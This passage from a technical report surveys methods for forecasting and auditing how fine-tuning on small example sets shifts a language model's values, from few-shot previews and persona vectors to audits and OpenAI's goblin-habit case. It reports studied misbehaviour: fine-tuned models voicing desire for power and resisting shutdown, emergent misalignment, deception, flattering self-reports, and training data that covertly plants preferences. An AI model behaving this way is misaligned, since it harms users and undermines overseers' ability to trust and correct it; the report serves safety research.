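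| Non-Western politics | +0.03 | −0.26 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Environment | −0.08 | −0.32 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | −0.02 | −0.17 | +0.15 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.03 | −0.14 | +0.14 | +0.21 |

Graham and colleagues conclude that the preview shows the direction of the later shift but understates its size, and can miss a subject altogether. This is accurate for the left-leaning set but too generous for the right-leaning set, where the preview worked on economics, showed almost nothing elsewhere, and pointed the wrong way on criminal justice. Five examples may be too few to overcome GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left. If so, the preview will be least reliable for values the model doesn't already have.

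The preview also failed for the snobbish music professor. Fine-tuning moved answers to new questions about music by −0.18, while the preview didn't move them at all. For the food-safety answers in a wellness voice, the preview predicted the right direction but only a third of the effect on questions about alternative medicine (+0.16, compared with +0.48 after fine-tuning).

An average can make a preview of fine-tuning look more accurate than it is. Graham and colleagues put ten of the examples in which an AI claims to be conscious into GPT-4.1's prompt. Across the 20 attitudes that Chua and colleagues had measured, the prompted model's average rate was 27.4%, close to the 31.5% after fine-tuning. But the two models' rates for individual attitudes differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The prompted model expressed a desire for more power in 87% of answers, compared with 51% for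 the fine-tuned model, and expressed support for AI systems improving themselves in 50%, compared with 94%.

The preview produced no broad misalignment with the insecure code. Graham and colleagues expected this, partly because a prompt is unlikely to override a model's safety training. But a developer who relied on the preview would get no warning of the best-known case of unwanted generalization.

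A shift in the preview is therefore a good reason to expect one after training, but the lack of a shift is weak evidence that the examples are safe. Suppose the developer of the fifty replies gives the model five of them, and the model then recommends therapy to the user who wanted help with a letter. The developer can rewrite the replies before training. If the model helps with the letter, the developer still has to test it after training.

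### Predicting how one value affects another

A developer who hasn't written any examples yet can base a forecast on the value itself. Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of them, once with 5,000 example answers per value and once with 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

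A language model scored how well each chosen action agreed with a value, from 0 to 1. Let a be the average score for value v₂ before training and a′ the average after training on value v₁. The effect of v₁ on v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same,

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose training on candour raises a model's score for kindness from 0.40 to 0.70. The most it could have gained is 0.60, so G is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. If the score falls from 0.40 to 0.10 instead, the model loses 0.30 of the 0.40 it had, and G is −0.75. Scaling the change this way lets us compare values that start at different levels, but it can also make small changes look important. A fall from 0.04 to 0.02 gives a G of −0.5, although the model hardly ever followed the value before training.

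Each combination of model and training method gives a table of 49 trained values by 66 tested values. To predict these tables, Liu and colleagues represented every value as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. They then checked whether training on a value raised the scores of similar values more than the scores of dissimilar ones.

The best methods that used the model's activations while it applied a value reached a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for methods that compared written descriptions of the values. Comparing the wording of answers that followed or opposed each value did substantially better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as using activations. Developers who can't access their model's activations can therefore compare example answers instead of descriptions.

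Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on candour may change kindness more than training on kindness changes candour. Because of this asymmetry, no method based on similarity could have scored much above 0.89, but that limit explains little of why the correlation was only 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 can help a developer decide which side effects to test first, but it is too low to rule any out.

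Liu and colleagues also used these similarities to predict how firmly a model would hold a group of values. They trained Qwen3-8B on 64 groups of six values, then inserted a statement contradicting the trained values into the model's side of the conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models trained on groups with more similar activations held on to their values better (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions did not reliably predict this (0.12). This suggests that a developer who wants to teach several values at once should check how similarly the model represents them, even if they sound compatible.

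### Projecting the training data onto persona vectors

One of the activation-based methods uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find it, the developer collects answers that show the trait and answers to the same prompts that show its opposite, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

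v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite.

This gives one candidate direction for each layer of the model. The developer adds each candidate to the model's activations in turn and keeps the one that brings out the trait most strongly.

The same vector can screen training data. For each prompt in the set, the developer compares the training answer with the answer that the untrained model would have given, and measures how much further the training answer lies along the vector:

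projection difference = average of [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v / ‖v‖,

where h is the average activation over an answer and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector. Subtracting the model's own answers is important because the subject of a prompt affects the activations too. Any kind reply about a bereavement might lie far along a vector for warmth, including the one the model already gives. What matters for training is how far the new replies differ from it.

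For the fifty replies, the developer might build one vector for concern and another for deflecting difficult conversations. If the replies lie further along the deflection vector than the model's own answers do, training on them may push the model toward deflection. The calculation also scores each reply, so the developer can reread the ones that push furthest in the wrong direction. Because the scores have no natural scale, the developer can compare them with those of a neutral set of about the same size.

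This kind of screening assumes that a direction found before training still corresponds to the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some support for this. In an experiment covering four traits, vectors taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, could still bring out the same traits in the finished chat model.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure failed to find a vector for some traits, although one taken from a related fine-tuned model worked. Failure to extract a vector for a trait therefore doesn't show that the model can't learn it.

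Using persona vectors also requires access to a model's activations, which commercial fine-tuning services don't usually provide. An open model might serve as a stand-in. Liu and colleagues found that the similarities between persona vectors agreed closely across their models and training methods (average correlation 0.84). But their models came from only two families, and they didn't use one model's vectors to forecast how training would change a commercial model.

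### Adding the data's average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast the effect of a training set without choosing a vector for each trait. They run the untrained model on the training examples and average its activations at the last token of each one. While the model answers test questions, they add this average to its activations, multiplied by a strength α:

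new activation = original activation + α × average activation of the training data.

They tried this on training sets that secretly convey a preference, such as a liking for pandas or for Ronald Reagan, without mentioning it. Keyword searches and a language model reading the data detected none of these preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item as its favourite:

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
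|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the United Kingdom. It got the direction right for Reagan but missed nearly all of the effect, and it was completely wrong about New York. Training on that set made the model much less likely to choose the city, and Wang and colleagues can't explain why. The method also overestimated the effect of a harmless set of instructions that never mentioned safety. It forecast that unsafe answers would rise from 40.75% to 52.1%, but the rate after training was 44.85%.

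Choosing the strength is also a problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as their forecast. A developer who hasn't trained the model can't pick the best strength this way, because there is no outcome to compare the results with, so the published figures probably overstate how well the method works. Too high a strength also makes the model produce nonsense.

A few examples can represent a large, uniform training set. The forecast for Reagan hardly changed when the researchers averaged only 4 examples instead of 256. The actual training used 8,747 examples, all with the same hidden preference, so the result doesn't show that the method can forecast the effect of training on only a few. Wang and colleagues expect the effect of mixed data to be harder to forecast.

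### From the training subject to other subjects

The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between a trait's rate in the training subject and its rate elsewhere can also serve as a forecast. Solved for the rate in the other subject, it is

p_out = Φ(α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a rate. To estimate α and β for a pair of subjects, the developer needs several earlier training runs with both rates measured. Suppose these give α = −0.5 and β = 0.8 (both invented). If the trait appears in 50% of answers in the training subject, the line predicts 31% in the other subject. At 84%, it predicts 62%.

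To make the forecast, the developer still needs the trait's rate in the training subject, and must either train the model to measure it or assume a target. The line therefore reduces the need for testing more than the need for training. It is most useful for planning, because it shows how much the trait can be expected to spread to other subjects if the model learns it to a given level.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the line applies to new models by repeatedly estimating it from four models and using it to predict the fifth model's rates. It typically accounted for 94% of the variation in those rates for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. In 7 of 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's average. An error of 10 points is small for predicting whether a trait will spread widely,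 but far too large for a product in which a harmful-answer rate of even 2% would be unacceptable.

The line also depends on the instructions given to the judge that scores the answers. The researchers scored about 547,000 answers twice, once with their own instructions and once with those from the original work on emergent misalignment. The judge labeled 25.4% of the answers unsafe under their instructions but only 4.3% under the original ones. Both sets of scores gave roughly straight lines, so the relationship seems real, but a developer has to use the same judge and instructions for the forecast and the final test.

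Training only the last three layers makes the forecast inaccurate. For unsafe advice in Qwen2.5-14B, the slope was lower than with full training for all ten pairs of subjects, typically by 0.28. A line estimated from full training would therefore overestimate the spread in a model trained this way that has learned the trait well.

How much a shallower slope helps depends on the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject. In the invented case, suppose that late-layer training halves the slope to 0.4 and leaves α unchanged. The forecast at 84% then falls from 62% to 46%, while the forecast at 50% stays at 31%. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared late-layer training with training only the first three layers. Among pairs of models with nearly equal rates in the training subject, late-layer training typically reduced unsafe answers in other subjects by about 2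 points. Among pairs where those rates were at least 50%, the typical reduction was 28 points.

In some models, training only the early layers made unsafe advice spread more than training the whole model did. For OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 1.15 with early-layer training and 0.82 with full training. Developers of anchor examples usually want a value to spread, so this result may be more useful to them than one showing reduced spread, although the experiment did not include training on a wanted value.

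### Forecasters trained on past results

The approach that takes the most compute is to collect the outcomes of many training runs and fit a forecaster to them. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 training sets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and excessive refusal. Each question asks whether training one of the models on one of the sets will clearly increase one kind of failure.

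They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless training sets tend to cause in the same model. The second condition is worth copying for any developer, since almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers a little.

Their best forecaster works as follows:

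1. A language model with search tools samples 100 to 200 of the training examples and writes a short report on any patterns that could corrupt a model.
2. Another language model reads the report and some of the examples, and scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push towards each failure.
3. The highest of these scores becomes a measure of how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour in general.
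4. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability, combines the two scores with how often the failure appeared in past training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

Chen and colleagues fitted the regression to results from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger models with training sets that were not used in the fitting. They measured accuracy as the probability that a case in which the failure increased gets a higher forecast than a case in which it didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

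| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading language models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| Language models shown how weaker models turned out after the same training | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| A language model given the four figures from the steps above | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression on the same four figures | 0.80 |

Given the four figures, a language model could rank the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probability estimates were much less accurate. A developer who only wants to know which of several drafts is riskiest might not need the regression, but would need it to judge whether a risk is 10% or 40%.

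The 0.80 partly reflects knowing that some failures are more common than others. A forecaster that used only the past frequency of each failure scored 0.71, but it gives every training set the same forecast for a given failure, so it can't help anyone choose between sets. Chen and colleagues also compared cases within a single kind of failure, which is more relevant to someone choosing between two drafts. There, adding the scores from reading the data raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80.

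The forecaster is much weaker at distinguishing between models. Only one of its four figures depends on the target model, and that figure had little effect. Chen and colleagues say the forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a training set is. It would therefore give nearly the same forecast for two models that respond very differently, as the models trained on insecure code did.

A forecast for a whole set also doesn't reliably identify the examples responsible for the effect. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations before training. This reduced misaligned choices compared with training on the full set, but for GPT-4.1, removing 244 at random reduced them further. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, removing the flagged examples had no clear benefit over keeping them.

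All 16 traits in the benchmark are undesirable, so the forecaster can estimate whether a training set will make a model more deceptive, but not whether fifty kind replies will make it more concerned for people.

### What has been tested on small sets

Only the few-shot preview has been compared with training on sets anywhere near the size of a developer's fifty examples.

| Method | What the developer needs | Training examples in the tests |
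|---|---|---|
| Few-shot preview | Prompts and a judge | 100 to 200 for politics and food, 600 plus ordinary data for consciousness |
| Similarity between values | Example answers, and preferably activations | 4,000 to 5,000 per value |
| Average activation of the data | Full access to an open model | 8,747 for the Reagan preference |
| Line between subjects | Earlier training runs with both rates measured | 2,048 or more |
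| Trained forecaster | Outcomes of many earlier training runs | 1,000 per set |

Even the preview has no published comparison for the smallest training sets. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 50 answers about office policy but didn't report a preview for that set.

The other methods may work less well on small sets, where a few unusual examples have more influence and results vary more between runs. The trained forecaster's probabilities may also be too high, even if it ranks the sets correctly, because it learned how often failures appear after training on 1,000 examples, and fifty examples might cause the same failures less often.

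Forecasting also saves less time when the set is small. Wang and colleagues' method took about 450 seconds for the panda preference on Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 seconds for the training it replaced. Fine-tuning an open model on fifty examples can take only a few minutes, so a developer can often train the model and test it. A forecast is still worth running while the replies are in draft, because if the result is bad, the developer can avoid polishing all fifty.

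It also helps to write down the forecast before training, including the expected direction and rough size of the shift in each held-out domain. After training on several sets, the developer can compare the forecasts with the results to see whether the preview works for this model and this kind of value. If the preview has repeatedly missed shifts on one subject, the developer should test that subject after every training run, whatever the preview shows.

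## Auditing the examples and the trained model

The person who chose a set of anchor examples knows what they are supposed to mean, and so can easily overlook what else they could mean. An auditor who didn't help choose them is less likely to make that mistake, but has to ask for several things, some of which the developer may never have written down.

| What the auditor asks for | Why |
|---|---|
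| Every example, with its system prompt and user messages | To judge the framing as well as the answers |
| A written account of the intended disposition, and of what should stay the same | To decide which changes are faults |
| The rival dispositions the developer considered, and the reasons for rejecting them | To find gaps in the list |
| The starting model, passes, batch size, learning rate and any other data | To repeat the training |
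| At least three training runs with different seeds | To separate the effect of the examples from chance |
| A matched control, trained in the same way | To separate the effect of the disposition from the effect of any training |
| The developer's forecasts from before training | To see which results were unexpected |

Many developers will have only one trained model and no control. An auditor who has the training settings can then train the missing models. Without the settings, the auditor can still test the finished model but can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from the examples. The developer should write down the intended disposition before anyone sees results, because afterwards they can describe almost any change as intended.

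### Reading the examples

Reading the examples takes little effort and gives the auditor ideas about what to test. Ye and colleagues, at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much readers can find this way. They used their November 2026 collection of 6,575 training sets that look ordinary but have side effects. The side effects cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm, threatening the user and talking as if it were the 1800s.

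To find the sets, they had language models write, rewrite or filter candidate examples, about 150 to a set. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the candidates and kept the ones that seemed to work. They then scored these sets again with stronger judges that the search had not used, so that a set couldn't get through just by exploiting the first judges' quirks. They scored three properties:

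- Elicitation is how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour. A judge gives each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and the average must exceed the range expected of the original model.
- Naturalness is how much the set looks like real training data. A judge sees two sets at a time and picks the more realistic one, and many such comparisons give each set a rating, as in chess.
- Surprise is how often language models fail to name the behaviour after reading the set. In one version they list four guesses, and in the other they choose from the eight behaviours.

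In one set, users ask about house plants, tidying a closet and a first trip to Japan, and the assistant gives sensible answers. After training on this set, the model responded to an insult with a string of apologies. None of the three language models that had read the set had picked loss of composure as its side effect. The effect was modest, and only 11 of the 80 test answers showed any sign of it.

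Ye and colleagues also trained five other models on every set, two from the Llama family and three larger Qwen models. For 72% of the sets, the behaviour increased in all five. The figure was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona and 55% for encouraging drunk driving. It was lower for sets whose behaviour no language-model reader had identified (53%) than for those whose behaviour the readers had identified (84%). An auditor who can't retrain a commercial model can therefore learn something by training a small open one on the same examples. But the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and some of the agreement may reflect changes that almost any fine-tuning causes.

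In the human study, 25 machine-learning researchers each read nine sets and chose one of the eight behaviours for each set. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. One set was a check that displayed its behaviour openly, and four people failed it. The other 21 researchers made 168 guesses about 64 sets and were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

After the study, the researchers trained two more models on each of the 64 sets and found that every set induced at least one behaviour besides its target, and most induced several. They decided to accept any behaviour a set induced as a correct answer. This made about four of the eight options correct on average, so random guessing would succeed about half the time. If only the target counts, the readers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. They did only slightly better than guessing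 under either rule.

A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86% of its trials on the same sets, but it named the target in only 57%. Most of the difference comes from one answer, "resisting shutdown", which it gave in 64 of the 82 trials where it missed the target. That answer counted as correct in 44 of those trials, which accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points between the two scores. Someone who always gave that answer without reading the examples would have been right about 43 of the 64 sets, or 67%, which is more than the researchers scored. The 57% is therefore a better measure of what the model learned by reading, and it is still far above 12.5%.

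Ye and colleagues think resisting shutdown is so common because fine-tuning makes the model more willing to engage with questions about being switched off, which the original model tends to answer with disclaimers or stock refusals. When they extended the collection to 18 behaviours, they added a stricter test. A set qualified only if it scored more than three standard deviations above the average of 40 models trained on random draws of 150 ordinary examples. An auditor can make the same comparison with a handful of models.

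When the researchers retrained the small model on 540 of the sets that had passed the stricter test, only 66% passed again, and most of those that failed had weak effects. The sets that did pass induced four other behaviours on average, so an auditor who finds one side effect still has reason to look for more.

The search favoured sets that are hard to read, and the participants typically spent under three minutes on each, so an auditor with a day to spend on one ordinary set may do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to approve a set just because nothing in it looks wrong. It helps to count how many replies end in the same recommendation and how many open with the same phrase, measure how long the replies are, and check whether any reply shows the disposition leading to a different action. The auditor can also have a language model list possible side effects without telling it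 what the developer intended. If the model is comparing two sets, the auditor should show them in both orders. Reversing the order reversed the verdict in 42% of the pairs where Ye and colleagues' judge gave a clear verdict both times.

### What a single rate hides

After reading the examples, the auditor tests the trained model. Most research on emergent misalignment reports one number for this step, the share of answers that a judge considers misaligned, often on just the eight original questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a November 2026 benchmark from researchers at ETH Zürich, measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and flattery.

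The researchers trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 trained models. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained matched controls on the same prompts with harmless answers. They tested each trained model on a pool of 3,202 items, leaving out those on its training subject. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, did not get a higher misalignment score for giving more of it.

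If a behaviour has a rate of r in the original model and r′ in the trained one, its shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. Suppose deception rises from 60% to 80% of answers and abuse rises from 0% to 20%. Both have gone up by 20 points, but the shift is 0.5 for deception and 0.2 for abuse. An auditor should report the plain rates as well, particularly for deception, which the original models already showed in 46 to 70% of answers.

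The single misalignment rate tracked the overall amount of change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across the 104 models. It was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, but their shift in discrimination was 0.18. Models trained on flawed mathematics answers also scored 0.00, but their shift in deception was 0.31. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

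The researchers report ability, coherence and refusals separately, because each can distort the other figures. A judge may mistake a model's wrong answers for dishonesty when the model has only forgotten facts, and a model that refuses more often can look safer without having better values. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points on standard ability tests, so part of the shift may come from lost ability. The benchmark excludes incoherent answers from the behaviour rates. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, so its rates are based on fewer answers, which may not be representative.

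Normal ability scores provide very little evidence about a model's values. Graham and colleagues found that their politically slanted training changed GPT-4.1's accuracy in school mathematics by no more than one point, and the training data had passed automated moderation. They also tested the models with 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views and 85 for hard-left views, many of them leading questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on right-leaning economics answers raised the model's score for extreme content from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left prompts. Because both scores rose, much of the change may be a greater willingness to go along with leading questions rather than a move to the far right. An auditor who suspects a trait should therefore test for its opposite too.

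The ETH benchmark has limits as a template for auditing anchor examples. It uses language models as judges and a single training run for each combination, and its training sets are all large. Its eight behaviours are general harms, and a set of anchor examples needs its own measures. For the fifty replies to people in distress, these might include how often the assistant recommends a professional, whether it helps with the request, and whether it agrees with false statements.

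The number of answers limits what an audit can rule out. If none of n independent answers shows a trait, the 95% upper confidence bound on the trait's true rate is about 3/n, so 100 such answers are consistent with a rate of up to about 3%. Repeated answers to the same question aren't fully independent, so asking more questions is better than sampling more answers to each.

### Testing with and without the training cues

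A model can pass all of these tests and still behave badly on prompts that resemble its training examples. The auditor can search the examples for likely cues: the subject, the format, the system prompt, the kind of user, and recurring phrases. The auditor then writes each test question in two versions, one plain and one with a cue.

Dubiński and colleagues used pairs like this to test their model trained on poisonous fish recipes. In one pair, both questions were about making a quick buck, but only one mentioned the maritime industry. The trained model scored the same as the original on a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention fish, so that test would have missed the misaligned answers that the cues triggered.

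Even with insecure code making up only 5% of their training data, models gave some misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a piece of code. The average rate of misaligned answers to such prompts rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some questions didn't. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, for example, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share and rarer at higher ones. They trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the difference was too large to be chance. An auditor should therefore look at the results for each question, and shouldn't assume that a trait is harmless because only three of the sixty examples show it.

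A cue can also change a model's answers without any help from the training. A question about the maritime industry might invite talk of smuggling from any model. The auditor can correct for this by putting both versions to the control model:

effect of training on the cue = [T(cue) − T(plain)] − [C(cue) − C(plain)],

where T is the rate of the trait in the trained model and C is its rate in the control.

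The intended disposition needs the same test, since it can become tied to a cue too.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights of both the original and the trained model can look for traces of the training in their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues use text that has nothing to do with the training data:

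1. They run both models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's, using a layer in the middle of the network, and average the results over all the samples.
3. They insert this average difference into the model while it processes a simple prompt, and list the words it makes more likely.
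4. They also add a multiple of the difference to the trained model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and read the answers.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". With the difference added, the model pitched high-growth shares when asked for a joke.

The researchers gave these activation results to an AI agent that had not seen the training data, and let it ask the models five questions. It identified at least the rough subject or nature of the training for 91% of 33 trained models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with fifty questions. The first agent described the training in enough detail to get a high grade for only 30% of the models. With only the activation results and no questions, it noticed a problem with the training data or the behaviour in three of the six models trained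 on bad advice. The method is therefore better at identifying the subject of the training than the resulting disposition.

An auditor who has the examples already knows their subject, but can still use the method to check that the developer handed over all of them. If the examples are about customer service and the traces are about investments, the auditor should ask what else the developer trained on. A strong trace is also a reason to look for the training subject in answers to unrelated questions.

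Finding no trace of the training data means little when the set has only sixty examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training a small model on fewer documents about invented facts weakened the traces, though the model also learned the facts less well. When half of the data was ordinary text, the agents on average identified no more than the general subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

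### Asking the model about itself

Asking the trained model what it values takes seconds, and the answer may sound convincing. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well such answers predict behaviour, using nine tests on twelve model versions from six laboratories. The tests covered behaviours such as flattery, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each subject and compared the predictions with the measurements. The table shows the average correlations over all nine tests.

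| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

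Models' predictions captured something of how AI systems tend to behave, but very little of how those systems differ. After seeing the questions, a model made predictions that fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than other models' (0.27 compared with 0.25). The predictions were also flattering. For harmful behaviours, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject. The larger, more recent models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, although the study was too small to rule out a slight improvement.

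Training a model to describe itself doesn't solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, which made them better at predicting it. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. The improvement also didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours.

The main experiments didn't use models that had just been trained on a narrow set, and a model might find it easier to report a trait that has just changed. A result from Baines and colleagues is evidence against relying on this. Their model, trained on documents about a charter, kept endorsing the charter after a few conflicting examples had largely stopped it from following it. An auditor can still ask the trained model and the control the same questions, and treat any difference as something to test. A trained model's assurance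 that it would never do something harmful shouldn't count in its favour.

### A worked audit of sixty examples

Suppose a company sells software to small shops and wants its assistant to be candid. It has written sixty examples in which a shopkeeper describes a plan and the assistant explains what is wrong with it. An auditor might proceed as follows (the case and its figures are invented).

The company supplies the examples, three models trained on them, and a matched control trained on vaguely encouraging answers of the same length to the same shopkeepers. Training took four passes with a batch size of one, for a total of 240 updates. The company had considered two rival dispositions, being candid only about business and finding fault with everything. It had rejected the second because the answers are friendly in tone.

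The auditor counts what the answers have in common. All sixty plans are bad, so the assistant never approves of one, and a friendly tone doesn't rule out fault-finding. In 44 answers, the assistant recommends cutting staff or hours. The company hadn't noticed this pattern because each recommendation made sense by itself. The auditor adds "takes the employer's side" to the list of rival explanations. Graham and colleagues found that training on 62 business questions, a set of about this size, shifted a model's politics.

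Next, the auditor writes forty questions for each measure and samples five answers to each question from every model. Each question about disputes between employers and staff has a plain version and one in which the user is a shopkeeper. The auditor also trains a few models on sixty randomly chosen ordinary examples, and their results are close to the original model's.

| Measure | Original | Control | Trained, three runs |
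|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a real flaw in a poem, an essay or code | 48% | 46% | 81%, 78%, 84% |
| Criticises sound work | 6% | 7% | 9%, 8%, 31% |
| Takes the employer's side, plain question | 35% | 36% | 38%, 41%, 37% |
| Takes the employer's side, shopkeeper asking | 37% | 39% | 66%, 61%, 70% |
| Refuses or becomes incoherent | 2% | 2% | 2%, 3%, 2% |

Candour has spread well beyond business, as the company hoped. In one of the three runs, the model also learned to criticise sound work, which the company would have missed if it had trained only one of the other two. Plain questions about staff disputes show almost nothing, but when a shopkeeper asks, the trained models' average rises from 38.7% to 65.7%, or 27 points. The control rises by 3 points, so the training accounts for about 24. Most of the company's customers would get this version of the assistant, because they are shopkeepers.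 The trained model says it is impartial when asked directly whether it favours employers, but the auditor gives this no weight.

These results don't show whether the recommendations to cut staff caused the shift, because the control lacks both the recommendations and the candour. The auditor therefore has the company write an equally candid version that finds most of the savings in rent, stock or suppliers, and train three more models on it. The rate when a shopkeeper asks falls to 43%, while candour about poems, essays and code stays near 80%. This is good evidence that the recommendations caused most of the shift.

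The company keeps the new version and replaces twelve of the bad plans with good ones, which the assistant approves, explaining why. It then trains five models, because a fault that appeared in one of three runs could easily be absent from the next three by chance. The auditor tests them on questions that nobody has used before, and keeps every version of the examples and the models in case users later report a fault that the audit missed.

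## Tracing an unwanted trait back to its training data

When users report a fault that an audit missed, the developer has to trace the behaviour back to the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both published cases of this in 2026, involving models already in public use.

### The goblin habit

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality.

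The first sign came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of them. Since the model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, both words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

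This time it checked where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the number of mentions per response was

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with the setting as without it. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

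The system prompt explained part of the difference, but not why the habit grew from one release to the next. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards it had used in reinforcement learning by comparing answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Because the compared answers were to the same task, the subject can't explain the difference in reward. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the words themselves.

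A reward for one personality doesn't by itself explain goblins in ordinary conversations. When OpenAI tracked the words during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It proposes this route:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often.
4. Developers reuse the model's answers as fine-tuning examples.
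5. Training on these examples strengthens the habit further.

The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also used raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same way, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The fourth step is most relevant to anchor examples. If a developer asks a model to draft fifty replies, the replies may show that model's habits, and the next model trained on them can learn those habits without any reward.

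OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding agent. The instruction only suppresses the words, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

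The explanation is convincing, but OpenAI doesn't report training two models that differ only in the reward, which would settle it. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this mainly shows that its prompt had been bringing them out.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted a similar habit in Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote 5% of the fine-tuning answers to include goblins, and in a later training stage they made goblin answers the preferred ones for 5% of the prompts. The resulting model discussed goblins in half of its answers on a suite of standard tests. A small share of the data can therefore spread such a habit widely, at least when both stages include it.

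### Training in business skills

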